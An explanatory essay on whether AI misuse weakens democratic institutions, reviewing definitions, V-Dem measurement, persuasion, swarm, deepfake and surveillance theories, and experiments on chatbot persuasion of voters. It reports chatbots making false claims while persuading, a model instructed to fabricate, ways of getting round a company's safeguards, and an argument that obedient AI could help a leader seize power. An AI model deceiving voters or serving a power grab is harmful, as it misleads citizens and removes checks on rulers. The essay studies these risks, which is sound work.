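# Does AI misuse cause democratic backsliding? Mechanisms, evidence and attribution

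## What democratic backsliding is and what would link AI misuse to it

Democratic backsliding is a substantial and lasting weakening of free elections, civil liberties or checks on the executive in a country that is a democracy. Political scientists were studying it well before generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request) reached the public. The two subjects are now linked because generative AI has political uses, some of them harmful. A campaign can use a chatbot to argue with voters one by one. A party or a private individual can publish a deepfake, which is AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video showing a person saying or doing something they did not. A government can automate the writing for an influence operation, which is a coordinated effort to shift opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind it. Police can also use face recognition, an older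 kind of AI, to identify people who went to a protest.

People already misuse AI in all these ways. It is much harder to establish whether the misuse weakens democratic institutions, and whether those institutions would have weakened anyway. Establishing this requires a definition of backsliding strict enough to exclude some bad political events, and a clear account of the steps by which AI misuse could damage a court or an election.

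### The definition, and executive aggrandizement

Political scientist Nancy Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) defines backsliding as the "state-led debilitation or elimination" of any political institution that an existing democracy depends on, and much of the literature uses this definition.

The word "existing" excludes an autocracy that becomes harsher, since it had no democracy to slide back from. Autocratization is the wider term for any move away from democracy, wherever it starts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and uses the term democratic breakdown for backsliding that turns a country into an autocracy. The distinction matters particularly for surveillance, because a tool that helps a dictatorship stay in power does not thereby weaken a democracy.

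"State-led" is the more demanding condition in Bermeo's definition. If a foreign intelligence service floods a country with forged videos, that is not yet backsliding under this definition, however much harm the videos do. Someone inside the state has to weaken an institution, and the forgeries count as a cause only to the extent that they helped that person do it.

Bermeo thought the term "backsliding" was too broad to be useful unless it was broken down, and divided it into six varieties. Classic military coups, "executive coups" (in which an elected leader suspends the constitution all at once) and blatant election-day fraud had become rarer since the Cold War, while the other three had persisted or grown. In a promissory coup, the plotters claim to be defending democracy and promise early elections. In strategic election manipulation, incumbents (the people or party in office) tilt the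 election in their favor long before polling day, for instance by restricting the opposition's access to the media, keeping its candidates off the ballot or rewriting the electoral rules. Most later work on backsliding focuses on the last variety, executive aggrandizement, in which an elected leader weakens the courts, legislature, media or opposition step by step, often by legal means.

Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan is one of Bermeo's examples of backsliding, and every step predates generative AI. Erdoğan's party won the 2002 election and raised its share of the vote in 2007 and again in 2011. In 2004 the government revised the penal code so that prosecutors could charge journalists for discussing subjects the authorities deemed controversial. A 2010 referendum gave the president the power to name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law let the justice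 minister appoint members of the High Council of Judges, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts. Another law allowed the intelligence service to collect data from any organization in the country without court approval. Each measure was enacted by a vote or by an elected official's decree. Bermeo considers this the defining feature of this type of backsliding, because it lets the leader present the change as the will of the people.

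### How V-Dem turns judgments into scores

To measure whether and how far a country has slid back, researchers most often use data from the V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) Institute at the University of Gothenburg. The data rest on expert judgment because laws don't always show how institutions behave. V-Dem gives the example of legislatures. Anyone can look up whether a parliament has the legal right to investigate the executive, but only someone who knows the country can say whether it does so in practice.

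Five experts typically rate each item for each country and year. One item concerns government censorship of the press and broadcasters. CNTI, a centre that studies news and technology, describes its scale as running from 0, where attempts at censorship are direct and routine, to 4, where the government rarely makes any. Experts differ in strictness, so one person's 2 may be another's 3. V-Dem therefore uses a statistical model to estimate how reliable each expert is and how each one uses the scale, partly from experts who rate several countries and partly from ratings of invented cases. The model produces a best estimate with a range of uncertainty. Further modelling combines related items into component scores between 0 and 1.

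The Electoral Democracy Index joins five such components: elected officials (O), clean elections (C), freedom of association (A), suffrage (S), and freedom of expression with alternative sources of information (X). Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, give the formula:

Electoral index = ½ × (O × C × A × S × X) + ½ × (O/8 + C/4 + A/4 + S/8 + X/4)

The first half of the index is a product, so a single weak component lowers the whole product. The second half is a weighted average, in which strength in one component makes up for weakness in another. If a country scored a perfect 1 on everything except freedom of expression, where it scored 0.5, its product would be 0.5 and its average 0.875. The index, which is the mean of the two, would be about 0.69. The product term reflects the idea that votes count for less when nobody can speak freely.

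The Liberal Democracy Index adds what the electoral one leaves out: equality before the law and individual liberty, constraints by the courts, and constraints by the legislature. V-Dem averages these three into a liberal component, L, and combines it with the electoral score, E:

Liberal index = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L

The exponent is chosen so that a country with an electoral score of 0.5 and a perfect liberal component scores exactly 0.5 overall. This limits how much good courts can raise the score of a country with poor elections.

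Neither formula includes public attitudes. Coppedge and colleagues treat attitudes and political culture as possible causes of democracy rather than parts of it. If deepfakes made citizens trust elections less, neither index would change unless the conduct of elections, the press, the courts or some other institution also changed. The list of contents that V-Dem (2026) publishes suggests that no item in the electoral index specifically mentions fake media or covert persuasion. An expert could consider these when judging whether an election was free and fair, but the index would not show their effect separately.

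### When a fall counts as an episode

Democracy scores can change from year to year for reasons other than politics. According to V-Dem's 2025 codebook, estimates can shift slightly when experts leave and others replace them. V-Dem therefore uses a rule to separate real declines from noise. As Nord and colleagues summarise it, a potential episode of autocratization begins when a country's Electoral Democracy Index drops by more than 0.01 in a year, and it counts as an episode once the drops total more than 0.1 within several years.

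Suppose a democracy's score falls from 0.80 to 0.77, then to 0.72 and 0.68. The total fall of 0.12 makes this an episode, and it counts as backsliding because the country began as a democracy. If the score instead fell from 0.80 to 0.76 and then rose to 0.78, this would not be an episode, because the score fell by only 0.04 before partly recovering.

The decline might still become an episode. Under the *Episodes of Regime Transformation Dataset (v2.0) Codebook* (Edgell, Maerz and colleagues, 2020), a decline ends chiefly when the score rises by at least 0.03 in a single year, recovers gradually by 0.10 over five years, or goes five years without a further fall of 0.01 or more. The rise from 0.76 to 0.78 is too small to end it. If the next two scores were 0.73 and 0.69, the total fall from 0.80 would be 0.11, and V-Dem would date the episode from the first drop. Had the score risen to 0.79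 instead of 0.78, the first drop would count only as a fluctuation. The number of episodes in the most recent years is therefore always provisional, which is a problem for research on a technology as new as generative AI.

A second limitation follows from the choice of index. The rule looks only at the electoral score, and the checks that executive aggrandizement often attacks first sit in the liberal one. Imagine a country with an electoral score of 0.80 whose liberal component falls from 0.9 to 0.6 because the government packs the courts and parliament stops asking questions. The Liberal Democracy Index drops from about 0.72 to 0.54. The Electoral Democracy Index does not move, and the rule records no episode. Of the Turkish measures, the prosecution of journalists bears on the electoral index through freedom of expression, while the removal of judges bears mainly on the liberal one. It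 makes sense to look at both indices, and at their components, before concluding that nothing happened. (Scholars also dispute how far expert ratings can be trusted at all, a dispute that bears on every country-level trend.)

### What does not count

Political change can be unwelcome without being backsliding. A party that has governed for twenty years may lose office, or voters may elect a candidate whom most newspapers consider unfit. A new government may leave a treaty, cut a benefit or reverse its predecessor's immigration policy. In all these cases the losers can still organise, publish, go to court and try again at the next election. The definition of backsliding covers damage to the institutions that let them do so.

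Less obviously, rising polarization is not democratic backsliding in itself, though people often treat it as a symptom and it may well be a cause. Two hostile camps can still count votes honestly and obey the same judges, so a measured rise in hostility between them is evidence about opinion rather than about how institutions are working.

Changes to the rules are the hardest to classify. Bermeo points out that established democracies routinely alter their laws on elections, communications and associations, and that such changes are not antidemocratic in themselves. A bad purpose is often difficult to prove. A new voter-registration law may be routine administration or the first step in an incumbent's plan to stay in power indefinitely, and the two can look alike on the day the law passes. A single law or election is seldom enough to distinguish them. The difference usually shows in whether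 successive changes make the executive harder to check or remove.

### Five links from AI to institutions

A causal path from AI misuse to backsliding needs five things to be true.

1. There is a capability. Some AI system can, for example, clone a candidate's voice from a short recording.
2. Somebody uses it for a political purpose.
3. The use reaches people or targets. Voters hear the recording, or the cameras pick out the protesters.
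4. Belief or behaviour changes. Listeners switch their vote, protesters stay at home, an editor drops a story.
5. Institutions change. Elections stop being competitive, a court loses its independence, or a liberty that exists on paper becomes too risky to exercise.

Most evidence bears on one or two of these links. An experiment in which volunteers believe a cloned voice provides evidence about belief, but doesn't show whether anyone will use the trick in a real campaign or reach many voters with it. A technology company that removes a network of fake accounts has good evidence of use but often very little about belief. A falling V-Dem score records institutional change but not its cause. Mistakes tend to come from treating evidence for one link as if it covered the rest, such as concluding that democracy is in danger because a cloned voice is convincing.

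Other things equal, surveillance also takes fewer steps than persuasion to cause backsliding. If the police identify every demonstrator and people stop demonstrating as a result, freedom of assembly has already shrunk in practice, without any change in election results. Persuasion must first move enough votes to change who governs or who can oppose the government, and those in office must then change institutions in ways their rivals would not have.

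Each link also raises the question of what would have happened without the AI use (the counterfactual). Without the voice cloner, the forgers might have hired an impersonator. They might have run the same campaign with paid writers. The same people might have seen some other falsehood and still voted as they did, and the government might have passed the same law.

Suppose a candidate is on course to win by 20,000 votes when a forged recording reaches 300,000 voters, and 2% of them (6,000) switch to the rival. Each switch narrows the lead by two votes, so the candidate still wins by 8,000. Now suppose that without AI the forgers would have spread the same story as a written rumour and moved 4,000 voters. The contribution of AI is then 2,000 switched votes, a third of the total. These votes don't change the result here, but they would in a race with an expected lead of 10,000. The rumour would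 have left the candidate ahead by 2,000, while the recording puts the rival ahead by 2,000.

The counterfactual is harder to establish for the institutional link, and Bermeo's account suggests why. Executive aggrandizement tends to occur where a majority already supports it and where failures in office and internal quarrels have already weakened the opposition. Such a leader has a motive to weaken the courts and is free to use AI against critics. The weak opposition is then a confounder, because it drives both the AI use and the political change and so makes them seem causally linked. Researchers have study designs that address confounding, but none is easy to apply to a whole country.

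### An election won by deception

In the close race, the forged recording decides the result, which defrauds the voters and deprives the losing candidate of an office. That is a serious harm, but it is not backsliding by itself, because the winner takes over the same office under the same courts and legislature, journalists can expose the forgery, and voters can remove the winner at the next election.

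Deceiving one electorate is not enough to count as backsliding in the institutions the definition names: elections, liberties and checks on the executive. Bermeo does count blatant election-day fraud as backsliding, and deceiving voters may be morally no better than stuffing ballot boxes. But when officials stuff ballot boxes, the state itself breaks the procedure that turns votes into power. After a deception, that procedure still works, although some people would have voted differently had they known the truth. Someone who holds that democracy consists mainly in reasoned public argument will see damage sooner, and V-Dem publishes a separate deliberative index based on that idea.

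AI deception in an election contributes to backsliding when it has lasting consequences. The winner may use the office to pack the courts or restrict the press. The deception is then one of the causes of backsliding, provided the defeated candidate would have left those institutions alone. Incumbents may also deceive voters regularly, with state money and the help of friendly regulators, until the opposition can no longer compete on tolerable terms. That would be what Bermeo calls strategic manipulation, carried out with new tools. Deepfakes can also contribute to backsliding without fooling any voters, if a government cites them, or the fear of them, as its reason for postponing an election, banning a party or licensing the press.

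## Theories of how AI could weaken democratic institutions

A theory that blames AI for backsliding has to explain how a change in what people believe or do damages elections, liberties or checks on the executive, because deceiving voters is not backsliding by itself. Researchers have proposed five main mechanisms. Three of them (cheap persuasion, false consensus and the loss of shared evidence) work by changing what citizens believe. Surveillance works mostly through fear, and automated enforcement reduces a government's need for officials who might refuse its orders. Sceptics mainly doubt the three mechanisms that depend on belief, and some researchers think AI may create problems for autocrats as well as help them.

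### Cheap persuasion

Persuading voters individually is slow because each doorstep conversation needs a canvasser. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, remove that limit. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues reviewed early experiments and concluded that the models' greatest potential impact was in producing persuasive material of roughly human quality quickly and cheaply. On this view, a chatbot that argues only as well as a person is still a serious political tool, because a campaign can run as many copies as it can pay for.

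Campaigns can also use AI to tailor each message to its reader. *Democratization in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024), the introduction to a journal's special issue, treats this "automated hyper-personalization" as the most significant new feature of AI for politics. A campaign against immigration could warn a retiree about pensions and a young environmentalist about overpopulation. Neither would see the other's message, and opponents would struggle to respond because they wouldn't have seen the messages either.

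*The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026) applies the argument to direct democracy, in which citizens can force a popular vote on a law by collecting enough signatures. Such campaigns used to need lawyers to draft the text, organisers to collect the signatures and a great deal of money to win the vote. Altman expects AI to make all of this cheaper. Popular votes can release political pressure that might otherwise turn into unrest, but in Altman's view only where voters deliberate and civil society is strong. AI would then bring more votes under worse conditions. Referendums matter for backsliding because persuading voters leads directly to a change in the rules. In Turkey, a referendum held long before generative AI let the president name most of the Constitutional Court.

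The theory covers capability, use, reach and belief in some detail, but except in referendums, any harm to institutions depends on what the winner does. The theory also requires one side to gain more from AI than the other, because two parties that can both persuade voters at a tenth of the old cost may cancel each other out. An incumbent with state money and access to government data on voters might gain much more than a challenger. If the theory is right, the side that uses AI more should win more votes than its funds and popularity would predict, and the winners should then weaken institutions that the losers would have left alone. A rise in the number of AI-written messages would show only that campaigns use AI.

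### False consensus

People judge a claim partly by how many others seem to accept it. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, observed that some people will believe a rumour and pass it on only after hearing it from more than one person. This is a sensible precaution unless a single operator controls all the apparent sources.

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) build a theory of political harm on this weakness. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they post, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Older botnets (networks of automated accounts) repeat the same material on rigid schedules, and platforms catch them by looking for accounts that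 behave too much alike. A swarm's accounts could make this harder by posting at different hours, using local slang and varying their phrasing.

In the scenario that Schroeder and colleagues describe, accounts run by one operator first settle into several unconnected communities and win followers. They then introduce the same opinion in each community, in terms that suit its members, and like one another's posts. Members see what appear to be independent people agreeing across political lines and take the opinion for a majority view. Some adopt and repeat it, so part of the consensus becomes real. Collective judgement suffers because the opinions are not independent. If a hundred strangers separately report that a polling station has closed, it probably has, but a hundred accounts run by one operator provide no more information than one.

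Schroeder and colleagues describe two main ways this could weaken institutions. A swarm could harass a journalist or politician until the target withdraws from public life, which removes a critic without changing anyone's opinion. It could also spread doubt about an electoral commission or a court until many citizens would accept a postponed election or a refusal to recognise certified results. The second pathway involves more steps and still requires a government willing to exploit that doubt. Schroeder and colleagues call their pathways conditional and identify trends that may counteract them, including a move to smaller online communities and greater reliance on verified outlets.

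*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which applies the theory to Africa, distinguishes swarms from human-led campaigns that use generative AI. It describes the components of a swarm as already emerging, but adds that nobody has yet proved that fully autonomous swarms are widely deployed. If swarms work as described, investigators should find hidden coordination among accounts that look unrelated, and real users' estimates of an opinion's popularity should rise before their own opinions change.

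In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran an influence operation on Twitter. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues take this as an example of how human labour, which is costly and slow to adapt, limits such operations, and AI would remove that limit. But if the audience was small because few people wanted the material, an AI swarm would have the same problem.

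### Loss of shared evidence

An inquiry into a minister's conduct can only succeed if the minister's supporters accept some of the evidence. In *Deep Fakes*, legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) argue that deepfakes threaten this because people believe forgeries and, less obviously, because they stop believing genuine recordings. A politician can then benefit from dismissing true evidence as fake, an advantage Chesney and Citron call the liar's dividend.

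According to the theory of the "liar's dividend", a politician caught out by a real recording can claim that it is a deepfake. The claim is plausible because convincing forgeries are possible and journalists and teachers have warned the public about them. The politician's advantage therefore grows as public education about deepfakes succeeds.

Suppose a genuine recording shows a minister ordering the police to harass a rival, and a voter will turn against the minister only if at least 80% sure that the recording is real. If the voter thinks that one such recording in 100 is forged, they are 99% sure and turn against the minister. After a year of warnings about forgeries, the same voter thinks that three in ten are forged, so they are only 70% sure and do not. The warnings can have this effect even if forgeries have not become more common.

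Chesney and Citron go on to argue that when the public loses faith in what it sees and hears, power flows to the people whose opinions are most prominent, which benefits leaders with authoritarian tendencies. This last step is the weakest, since general doubt also protects opposition politicians who lie. Doubt favors incumbents if they have more to hide, or if they control the main broadcasters and can make their version of events the most familiar. If the theory is right, we would expect politicians to dismiss genuine recordings as AI-made, lose less support when they do (which experiments have tested), and escape courts or inquiries that would once have held them to account.

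Simon and Altay (2025) suggest in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the damage may be smaller than expected, because viewers rely on the source of a recording more than on how realistic it looks. A poor phone video from the BBC therefore has more influence than a polished one from a stranger. This protection depends on the survival of trusted outlets. Simon and Altay also cite an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. This is reassuring about forgeries but less so about the liar's dividend, since people who doubt true news may also believe a politician who dismisses a real recording as fake.

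### How a ruler learns who is disloyal

People under a repressive government have good reason to hide what they think, a practice the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. It protects them, but it also keeps the ruler from knowing what they think, because frightened people show the same support in public as loyal ones.

Rulers have traditionally relied on terror to make up for this ignorance. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) points out that the horror of the punishment has to compensate for the low chance of detection. If a government detects one disloyal act in 100 and punishes it with ten years in prison, the expected penalty is about five weeks per act. If it could detect half of them, a sentence of about ten weeks would create the same expected penalty. Better surveillance therefore lets a government intimidate people with less visible brutality, which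 attracts less attention at home and abroad.

Guriev and Treisman had already found that autocrats were becoming less violent. Among leaders of non-democracies who lasted at least five years, 62% of those who took power in the 1980s had more than ten political killings a year under their rule, compared with 28% of those who took power in the 2000s. They explain the change as a shift to informational autocracy, in which a regime keeps power mainly by controlling what people believe about its competence and uses little open violence. Rulers of such regimes hold elections, talk about growth and public services, and harass selected opponents under non-political pretexts. New surveillance technology helps them find those opponents before they act.

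*A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020) presents a formal model in which citizens cannot directly observe whether their leader is competent. They infer it from their living standards, state propaganda and what a well-informed elite reports through independent media, and they overthrow a leader they judge incompetent. The leader can pay for propaganda, censor the media, buy off the elite or equip the police. All of this costs money that could have raised living standards, so a leader who overspends on control reveals their incompetence.

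The model does not include AI, but AI could make propaganda, censorship and policing cheaper, which would let an incompetent leader hide the truth with less harm to living standards. In an earlier version, *How Modern Dictators Survive*, Guriev and Treisman found that censorship and buying off the elite are substitutes. If AI mainly makes censorship cheaper, rulers should spend less on winning over editors and more on silencing them, a shift researchers could in principle observe.

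The theory is relevant to both backsliding and established autocracies, because many informational autocrats first win office in elections, and Guriev and Treisman describe the boundary between informational autocracy and low-quality democracy as fuzzy. Their examples include Viktor Orbán's Hungary.

### Why watching a few people could matter more than persuading many

Granovetter's threshold model shows how much a ruler might gain from knowing who the opponents are. In a simple example, 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must join a protest before that person will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person at 0 starts alone, which brings in the person at 1. Those two bring in the person at 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

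If the police detain the people with thresholds of 0, 1 and 2 that morning, there is no protest, because the most willing person left needs to see three others and sees nobody. This happens even though none of the remaining 97 has changed their mind. A propaganda campaign that convinces the 50 most reluctant people never to join would still leave the other 50 protesting. Persuading the three most willing people would work as well as detaining them, but they are presumably the hardest to persuade.

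In general, let F(r) be the share of people whose threshold is r or lower. If a share r is protesting now, F(r) will be protesting in the next round, and the crowd stops growing when F(r) = r. Average opinion is a poor guide to where that point lies. If thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, about four people end up protesting when the standard deviation (a measure of spread) is 12, but nearly everyone does when it is 13. Kuran applied similar reasoning to the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe. Because people had concealed their thresholds, regimes looked secure until shortly before they fell.

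A protest is harder to prevent when several people are willing to start it. Suppose ten people have a threshold of 0 and the other 90 have one each of the thresholds from 1 to 90. Any one of the ten can set off the whole protest, so the police have to identify all of them to prevent it. If the police have a 50% chance of identifying each one, independently, they find all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. If the chance is 95%, they succeed about 60% of the time. Improvements in surveillance could therefore make little difference for years and then suddenly make a large one.

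Macy and Evtushenko (2020) add that a little randomness in individual behavior makes such cascades less sensitive to small changes in the crowd, because someone may join on impulse and fill the gap left by an arrest. Granovetter's model also treats thresholds as fixed, but arrests may anger people enough to lower theirs.

Surveillance of this kind damages freedom of assembly even if it doesn't change an election result. If this theory is right, fewer protests should start and organisers should be detained beforehand, while private discontent stays the same. Successful propaganda would also reduce protest, but by reducing the discontent itself. Statistical studies of facial recognition have tested whether protest falls, but researchers would also need some measure of opinion to tell the two explanations apart.

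### Replacing officials who might refuse

Leaders who use surveillance still need people to act on it. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that needing other people's cooperation has been one of the main checks on anyone trying to seize power. Soldiers can refuse to fire, clerks can delay, and officials can resign or tell a newspaper. If AI systems take over enough of these people's work and obey whoever controls them, a leader no longer needs such broad cooperation.

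Suppose an illegal order to monitor opposition candidates has to pass through 200 officials, each with an independent 2% chance of leaking it. The chance that the order stays secret is under 2%. If software does most of the monitoring and only ten officials need to know, the chance rises to about 82%.

The argument concerns what AI can do, how it is used and how that use affects institutions. It does not require any voter to change their mind. The strongest version involves AI that is more capable than the best human experts in fields such as military strategy and cyberattack. A milder version involves routine work such as reading messages or compiling lists of people to investigate. Evidence for the argument would include governments moving sensitive tasks from staff with legal duties to systems under a leader's direct control, followed by fewer refusals and leaks. A smaller payroll would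 not be enough evidence, since governments also automate to save money. Automation may also make abuse easier for a court to trace if the system keeps good records.

### The sceptical theory

Simon and Altay break the fear of AI misinformation into three premises: AI helps producers of falsehoods more than producers of reliable information, the falsehoods reach people and hold their attention, and the falsehoods then persuade them. Simon and Altay accept the first premise for the sake of argument and regard the second as the main bottleneck.

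Simon and Altay argue that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. Regular readers of misinformation seek it out because it fits their views, group loyalties or resentments, not because they have special access to it. The supply is already ample, since anyone can mislabel a photograph, slow down a video or lie. Adding to it increases consumption only where demand is unmet. They accept that AI-made content could have more effect where little other information circulates, but doubt that it would be more effective there than other content.

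Attention is the other constraint. This argument draws on the work of Andreas Jungherr and Ralph Schroeder. Readers have a fixed amount of time, and political messages compete for it with entertainment and with one another. Suppose a campaign spends $6 to find a voter willing to listen and $4 on the conversation itself. If one conversation in 100 wins a vote, each vote costs $1,000. A chatbot that did the talking for free would only reduce that to $600.

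Simon and Altay also argue that politicians' willingness to lie and break norms mattered much more in recent elections than AI did. They consider intimidation of election officials, disenfranchisement of voters and attacks on journalists more pressing threats. This objection is especially strong for backsliding, because a leader with a loyal majority can pack a court without deepfakes. If the sceptics are right, AI-made falsehoods should mostly replace older ones and reach the same small audience, and backsliding should depend on leaders' motives and their opponents' weakness, regardless of how much AI is used.

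The sceptical case is convincing against the idea that a flood of fake articles will overwhelm voters. It is weaker for people who ask chatbots political questions, because they are already paying attention. It also relies on trusted news outlets, and executive aggrandizement often includes attacks on those outlets. Simon and Altay limit their argument to broadly democratic systems. Demand and attention also matter little for surveillance, because a camera can identify protesters whether or not they notice it.

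### Burdens on autocrats and help for citizens

AI can also improve political debate and help citizens participate, and any estimate of its net effect has to count these gains. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which a language model suggested less hostile wording to Americans arguing about gun control. Participants accepted about two thirds of the suggestions, and when they did, the quality of the conversation and respect between opponents improved. Altman fears for direct democracy but expects that AI will let one motivated citizen draft a law that once needed a team of lawyers.

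Scholars have misjudged a new technology's effect on democracy before. *Democratization in the age of artificial intelligence* recounts that many scholars in the early 2000s hoped the internet would be a "liberation technology" for people under authoritarian rule. After the failed transitions of the Arab Spring, research turned to how governments used the same tools for surveillance and repression.

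Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* that AI does not simply make autocracies stronger. China has one of the world's most advanced digital surveillance systems, yet recorded incidents of dissent have continued to rise, and large protests against COVID lockdowns broke out in 2022. People are still angry about unpaid wages and seized land when censors delete their posts, and heavy monitoring may reduce the trust the government depends on. Carrozza and colleagues concede that surveillance may be suppressing further dissent that nobody can count.

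Carrozza and colleagues also note that control in China depends on a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and police, which suggests that AI has so far supplemented the work of people who cooperate with the government more than it has replaced them. Governments without such a network can now buy important parts of a surveillance system ready-made. Carrozza and colleagues therefore expect AI to matter most in countries that are already moving away from democracy. In those countries it is also hardest to separate AI's effect from a decline that was already under way.

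## Experiments on AI persuasion of voters

The cheap-persuasion theory is the easiest of these to test, because a researcher only has to put a voter in front of a chatbot. Researchers usually ask people for an opinion, assign them at random to a persuasive conversation or a control group, and then ask again. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, so the control group shows what the others would have believed without the conversation, and any gap between the groups afterwards is the conversation's effect. These experiments don't measure how many voters would talk to a political chatbot without being paid, or what they would do on polling day.

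### Chatbots in three national elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. In the US experiment, about two months before the vote, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers instructed the model to be respectful, keep to the facts and tailor its case to each person's stated preferences. The experiment had no neutral conversation group, so each group served as the other's control.

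Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published alongside the study. They put the effect of ordinary political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. (A percentage point is the plain difference between two percentages, so a rise from 40% to 43% is three points.)

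The effects on intended votes were of similar size. After the conversation, people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than people who had talked to the pro-Trump one. That gap combines the effects of both chatbots. Compared with participants' earlier answers, the pro-Harris chatbot increased intended votes for Harris by 2.1 points, and the pro-Trump chatbot increased intended votes for Trump by 1.4.

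In Canada the gaps between the two groups were 8.4 points for Mark Carney's vote and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre's. In Poland they were 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki. The American effect was probably smaller because few Americans were still undecided about Trump. An experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, on which fewer people have settled views, produced shifts of more than ten points on the 100-point scale.

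Much of the persuasive effect came from factual claims. When Lin and colleagues told the Canadian chatbot to avoid facts and evidence, the rise in Poilievre's intended vote fell from 7.2 points to 2.5. Some of the claims were inaccurate, and in all three countries the chatbots made more of these when they argued for the right-leaning candidate.

### Persuasion and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger set of experiments on what makes a chatbot persuasive. About 77,000 UK participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o,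 moved opinion by 11.8 points.

Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Later training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be equal in size differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also built a scoring model that picked, from at least 12 draft replies, the one most likely to change the participant's mind. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a leading company's best system, and so avoid any safeguards that company had built in.

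Tailoring arguments to the individual added only 0.4 points on average. This counts against the theory that "automated hyper-personalization" is the most significant new feature of AI in politics. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that targeted messages did little better than a single generic one, and that interaction added little benefit. In the larger study, however, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

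The most persuasive instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which shifted opinion by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. It also made some models less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 81% of the claims they checked were accurate overall, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% under this instruction. They estimated that a chatbot combining every effective technique would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be false.

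In a further test, the researchers told a model to make things up. It produced more false claims but was no more persuasive, which suggests that the falsehoods were not what persuaded people. The errors look like a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly, but voters are still exposed to them.

Instructing a model to supply facts does not always make it more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instruction on newer systems. The instruction made Anthropic's Claude somewhat more persuasive but cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20 points to 11.

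Newer models have also become more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with people offered £1,000 prizes, including world-champion debaters and professional canvassers. Relative to a control group that had a non-political chat, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points and the canvassers by 6.9. The chatbots moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers.

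Speed explains most of the chatbots' advantage. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the chatbots wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a chatbot to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants were also poor at noticing errors. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had lied. Early versions of the cheap-persuasion theory assumed arguments of roughly human quality, which is now an underestimate for text.

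### How long the effect lasts

A change of opinion can affect an election only if it lasts until the vote. In the UK experiments on 707 issues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Lin and colleagues contacted their American participants again more than a month later, about a third of the effect remained.

The American figure comes from comparing each person's immediate change with the change that remained at follow-up. Someone who had moved ten points toward a candidate was, on average, still 3.4 points from where they started. This method is less reliable than comparing the two randomly assigned groups, because people who moved a lot may differ from people who didn't. At follow-up, the two groups' candidate preferences no longer differed significantly. The remaining gap was about the size one would expect if a quarter of the initial effect had lasted, but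 the sample was too small to distinguish it from zero.

The longest follow-up comes from the contest with human persuaders. Five to ten months after the conversation, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Because the effects fade, a campaign would do best to hold its conversations shortly before polling day, when its opponents are also most active.

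### From opinions to signatures

Most of these experiments measure what people think, but *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured their actions. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, a chatbot tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty or electoral reform. A control group talked to a chatbot about a neutral topic such as recycling. To count as a signatory, a participant had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

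The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Participants also gave more money to the organisation. These are large effects for conversations that lasted about seven minutes.

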